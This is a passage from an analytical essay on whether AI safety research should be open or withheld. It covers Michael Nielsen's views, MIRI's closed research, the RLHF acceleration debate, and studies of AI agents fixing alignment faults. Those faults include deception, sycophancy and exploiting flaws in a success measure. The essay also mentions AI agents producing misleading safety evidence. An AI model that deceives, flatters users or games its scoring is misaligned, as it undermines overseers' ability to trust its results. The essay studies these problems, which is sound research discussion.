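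In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen wrote that he believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he had never so desperately hoped to be wrong. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of his, objected that if a single ASI is going to end up in charge, aligning it is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment is one necessary part of making ASI safe, but that companies will always pay for plenty of it because it improves their products.

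Nielsen's worry is different from MIRI's, and secrecy would do little about it. MIRI feared that its ideas would reach capabilities researchers. In Nielsen's account, most of the harm comes from using alignment techniques, whether or not anyone publishes them. A company that keeps a technique secret can still use it to sell a better product and spend the money on a more powerful system.

Nielsen proposes building up governance and defences outside the AI companies. He compares the problem to fire. Nobody tries to make matches that cannot burn a house down, but the United States spent about $273 billion in 2014 on protection such as safer buildings, and still lost $55 billion to fires. He suggests that people choosing what to work on ask whether their work makes AI companies "more central and powerful" or builds capacity elsewhere in society. A closed safety team inside an AI company would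 usually fail this test, even if it never leaked anything.

### What Nielsen says about secrecy

Nielsen does want people to withhold some things. In 2023 he accepted that vague accounts of how AI might end the world are frustrating, but called the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve", because a fully convincing account would also be a set of instructions. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives the example of Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer who said publicly that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, without describing it. Even this prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs.

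In 2026 Nielsen followed his own advice by cutting a section on specific viruses with pandemic potential from the published text of a talk. Everything in the section was already public, but he saw no good reason to collect the details in one place. Bostrom has the same worry, that drawing attention to dangerous information can increase the risk even when the information is already public.

Nielsen has less faith in secrecy as a general solution. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of dangerous pathogens, which an attacker could use as a guide. He wrote in 2024 that keeping this work private would only partly solve the problem, because insiders can be dangerous too. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

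AI know-how is also hard to contain. Nielsen described researchers in San Francisco who share houses, go to the same parties and move between the leading companies, which California's rules on non-compete agreements make easier. He thought this spread of know-how mattered more than whether companies release their models, and that it would probably be harder to stop. He wrote that restricting openness might reduce some harms in the very short term but would have many bad effects.

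Nielsen thinks there are far more possible technologies than anyone will ever find. This gives withholding more support, because an idea that nobody publishes might stay undiscovered. He accepts that basic technologies such as the wheel may be an exception, where secrecy is pointless because somebody else will soon make the same discovery. However, he does not conclude that withholding a single result would keep it undiscovered, and thinks it is probably easier to stop certain kinds of research than to prevent a specific discovery.

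Nielsen has become more supportive of companies releasing AI models for anyone to use and modify. In 2023 he thought the safety argument for open-source AI "breaks down completely over the longer term". He saw the basic problem as people having too much power, which sharing that power more widely would make worse. By the end of 2024 he weakly believed that open models would make the world safer on balance if companies and governments were building closed ones anyway, since more people could look for problems and solutions. In 2025 he was "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of open frontier models, partly because outsiders could test them more aggressively.

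That view concerns finished models, and Nielsen has said less about how openly researchers should share ideas. In September 2023 he argued in *Sporadica* against a centralized "Manhattan Project for AI Safety". He preferred many parallel efforts with very different ideas because AI safety researchers understand very little about even the basics, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb already understood most of the relevant physics. This resembles his enthusiasm in the book for bringing many minds to a problem, but parallel groups can work in secret too. In the same note he warned that much safety work is also capabilities work.

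In these essays, Nielsen neither retracts the case for open science he made in *Reinventing Discovery* nor reconciles it with his later views. He also gives no rule for which alignment results to publish. If deep understanding always brings dangerous power, then a method that speeds up understanding brings the danger closer, even in fields where nobody now sees a reason for secrecy. He still favours arguing about the risks in public, and ended the 2025 essay's postscript by defending "a robust discussion of what is actually true". In 2024 he listed "Is open source AI a good idea or not?" among the pieces he still hoped to write.

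## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence on each point

Nielsen's case for openness and MIRI's case for withholding both depend on empirical claims. Evidence is limited, but studies and disputes since 2023 have added some on each main point.

### Can alignment researchers recognize good work?

Nielsen's model requires a shared praxis, meaning a common body of knowledge and techniques. The Alignment Forum's founders hoped that public discussion would help create one, while MIRI expected outsiders to misunderstand its early work. Two studies from August 2026, both involving Anthropic, suggest that having a shared praxis depends on whether the problem comes with a test.

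In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score.

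The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 percent, it closes half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean. This penalizes uneven results, so closing 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another scores 30 percent, not the 50 percent an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they hid another test from the agents.

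In an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 percent for exploiting flaws in a measure of success, and they also improved results on the hidden tests. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

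That comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the ideas could be compared by their test results, so nobody had to agree on whose were more promising. Alignment researchers therefore have something like a shared praxis for faults they can already measure.

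In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton studied judgment where no such test exists. They used an AI model to write 135 safety research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to rate them. Four researchers rated each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion did not help overall, and afterwards researchers agreed with members of the other pair 49 percent of the time. Agreement rose only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59 to 68 percent.

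To build a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with those choices 77 percent of the time. The best AI model they tested agreed 60 percent of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. The 77 percent applies only to these clear-cut cases, so it overstates how often safety researchers agree about an ordinary pair.

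Recordings of the discussions help explain why. Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 32 percent of the disagreements, and more time might have resolved many of these. But 23 percent came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, and another 21 percent from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A shared praxis would have to settle these last two kinds of disagreement.

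The *TASTE* study may underestimate how well researchers can judge proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing it calculated that raters had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. They also sometimes judged work outside their specialty. Still, a busy expert may spend less than ten minutes on many forum posts.

Researchers who agree may all be making the same mistake. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents could produce badly misleading evidence that a system is safe without meaning to deceive anyone. One reason is that research results share assumptions and methods, so a hundred studies may all be wrong in the same way. Human researchers have common biases too, and adding contributors helps much less if they all tend to miss the same things.

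Research can be hard to check even when everything is published. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which AI agents produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes per run. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

A better test of research judgment would be to carry out both proposals in a random sample of pairs and see whether the proposals researchers preferred produced more useful results. Someone would still have to judge usefulness, but that should be easier for a finished result than for a plan.

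### Does shared alignment work speed up capabilities?

The most thoroughly argued case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards solving harder alignment problems. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 set off a race between AI companies.

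Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work by arguing that researchers cannot make much progress on difficult alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions and seen how they fail. More ambitious methods also use the same ingredients as RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue in front of a human judge and must also learn from scarce human feedback.

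As for the harm, Christiano thought other training methods worked nearly as well and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He also doubted that slowing AI down by keeping it less useful would gain much, because he expected people to underestimate what AI could do and then catch up abruptly. He expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

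One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano attributed that success to the chat format, the ease of access and the public's surprise at how good language models had already become. But he accepted that $10 billion was plausible once the critic explained that total AI investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion, making the increase 2 to 5 percent.

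They still disagreed about how much time that amounted to. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Both were informed guesses, and nobody has measured the effect.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, briefly looked like a natural experiment in training a chatbot without RLHF. The critic called the result "economically unviable", relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

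Another reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would soon have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most science mainly makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it means he cannot dismiss the harm merely because someone else would have done the work later.

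Nielsen concluded from the exchange that alignment techniques will speed up powerful AI. Christiano accepts that there was some acceleration, so the two disagree about how much there was and what was gained in return.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both amounts matter. Suppose alignment researchers need 12 years to make powerful AI safe, while other researchers need 10 years to build a dangerous system.

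| Policy | Alignment ready | Dangerous AI arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 12 years | 10 years | Alignment is 2 years late |
| Publish, saving alignment 3 years and capabilities 6 months | 9 years | 9.5 years | Alignment is 6 months early |
| Publish, saving both 3 years | 9 years | 7 years | Alignment is 2 years late |

In this simple model, publishing narrows the gap only if it saves more time for alignment research than for capabilities research. In the last case, the gap stays the same but dangerous AI arrives three years sooner, which is worse than publishing nothing if governments also need time to prepare.

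By this reasoning, the work on RLHF would have been worthwhile if it saved alignment researchers a year, even if ChatGPT as a whole sped up AI progress by the 16 weeks the critic estimates. Christiano's post doesn't estimate how much time it saved them. One participant who had worked on RLHF conceded in the comments that the follow-up methods had needed models about a hundred times larger than expected. In hindsight, researchers might have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF.

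The dispute is also mostly about doing the research and using it in products, and less about publishing it. OpenAI published its first results early on. Yet according to the critic, when ChatGPT appeared, the only other capabilities lab that had set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. If that is right, the papers spread the technique slowly and ChatGPT's success spread it far more, so keeping the papers secret might have changed little.

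RLHF is a single case, and people discuss it because it was so successful. A fairer test would take a large sample of alignment papers, including the many that nobody used, and trace how often capabilities teams and safety teams used each one.

### Does closure help the group that closes?

MIRI expected closure to speed up its research, whereas Nielsen's case for designed serendipity implies that a closed group will get stuck more often.

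A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, later said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The same employee considered MIRI's earlier work on agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and decide) a clear success whose ideas had become basic to the field. MIRI had published much of that earlier work. In 2023 MIRI began shifting its priorities towards policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to progress fast enough.

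Comparing MIRI's open and closed programmes cannot show whether secrecy caused the later one to fail. The two also differed in subject, timing and some of their staff, and the later one was a long shot from the start. Most ambitious research fails, whether or not anyone publishes it. A single case cannot show how the same project would have gone in the open. For the same reason, a success would not have shown that secrecy helped. Comparing the programmes by their influence is also biased, because published work has more opportunity to become influential.

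Outside critics complained that they could not evaluate the research, which is a separate issue from why it failed. One pointed out that an organisation may publish nothing because its work is dangerous, because it has produced nothing worth publishing, or because its staff enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets. A donor can't tell which is true. Another asked MIRI for at least a list of its safer projects and the number of hours it had spent on the others.

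MIRI's employee replied that the institute declined to publish full lists of its outputs and spending because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. It accepted that donors who wanted more certainty should give less. That is a reasonable thing to ask of donors, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an organisation is withholding information for safety or because it prefers to be left alone.

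One reader sympathetic to MIRI doubted that its earlier openness had been worth much. MIRI had once prepared a set of formal papers for a conference, but hardly anyone read or built on them, and the reader had wasted much of the time spent trying to understand the institute's earlier work. The reader still thought secrecy was damaging public discussion, because people had good reasons to stop sharing their thinking but no plan for keeping the discussion going once they stopped.

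The closest thing to a controlled experiment used AI agents. Chen and colleagues' agents posted every result, along with its code, to a shared forum. In an attempt to reduce sycophancy, five agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap with the forum and 17.1 percent without it, when they could not read each other's results. Removing a shared survey of earlier research cut the share from 29.4 to 20.7 percent.

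This supports Nielsen only weakly, because each figure comes from a single run. The agents could also use a score to decide which of their colleagues' ideas to copy, while MIRI's researchers had no such score. And the test isolated individuals from one another, whereas MIRI's staff could still talk among themselves.

The experiment also somewhat supports MIRI's view that isolated groups find it easier to develop a new way of looking at a problem. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods were versions of one technique from the published literature. That is efficient if the technique is good, but if the whole field has started from the wrong idea, a group that has read less of the literature may be more likely to notice.

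MIRI could let a few outsiders examine its closed research in confidence and report on why it failed. This would make MIRI's case more informative and save others from repeating the same work.

### Who decides what to withhold?

Partial sharing means telling people enough to protect themselves, or showing the work to a few of them, without releasing all of it. Supporters of withholding need partial sharing to work, because otherwise they must choose between telling everyone and telling no one.

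In a recent example, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they said that newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies also moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

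The announcement gave the public something useful to do without giving attackers a method. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so outsiders had some reason to believe it. But attackers also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may too, and secrecy may only give people time to switch.

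Alignment research is harder to share in this way. A cryptographer can tell people to switch algorithms without explaining the old one's flaw, whereas the useful part of an alignment result is often the idea itself. Also, no agency has an established role in confirming that an unpublished theory of alignment is correct and too dangerous to release. A researcher can still show the theory to a few trusted colleagues, but they will often share the researcher's assumptions.

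The decision is even harder when the organisation making it has money at stake. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

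Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

It isn't clear from the public accounts who was right, because we don't know exactly what information the researchers shared or what they had permission to share. A company may have good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders, even those who work on safety. But here OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and it also had a commercial interest in what METR learned.

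Companies also withhold research for reasons that have little to do with safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could use, or results that made its own models look bad. Neither kind of paper is an infohazard in the sense that worried MIRI, although papers describing useful innovations might also speed up capabilities.

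Companies publish some alignment work despite commercial pressure. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks publicly, while Baig and colleagues offer their data to AI safety researchers on request. Restricting access to a test can have a harmless purpose, because a test is less useful once models have trained on the answers.

Outsiders could more easily tell whether a company withheld a result out of concern about misuse or out of commercial interest if the company said who may see the result and when it will reconsider. A company worried only about misuse should be willing to show the result to an independent safety evaluator that can keep it secure. If it refuses, or withholds a finding merely because it is embarrassing, commercial interest is the more likely motive. An outside body could check companies' motives by reviewing a sample of withheld papers in confidence and publishing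 how many each company withheld for each reason.
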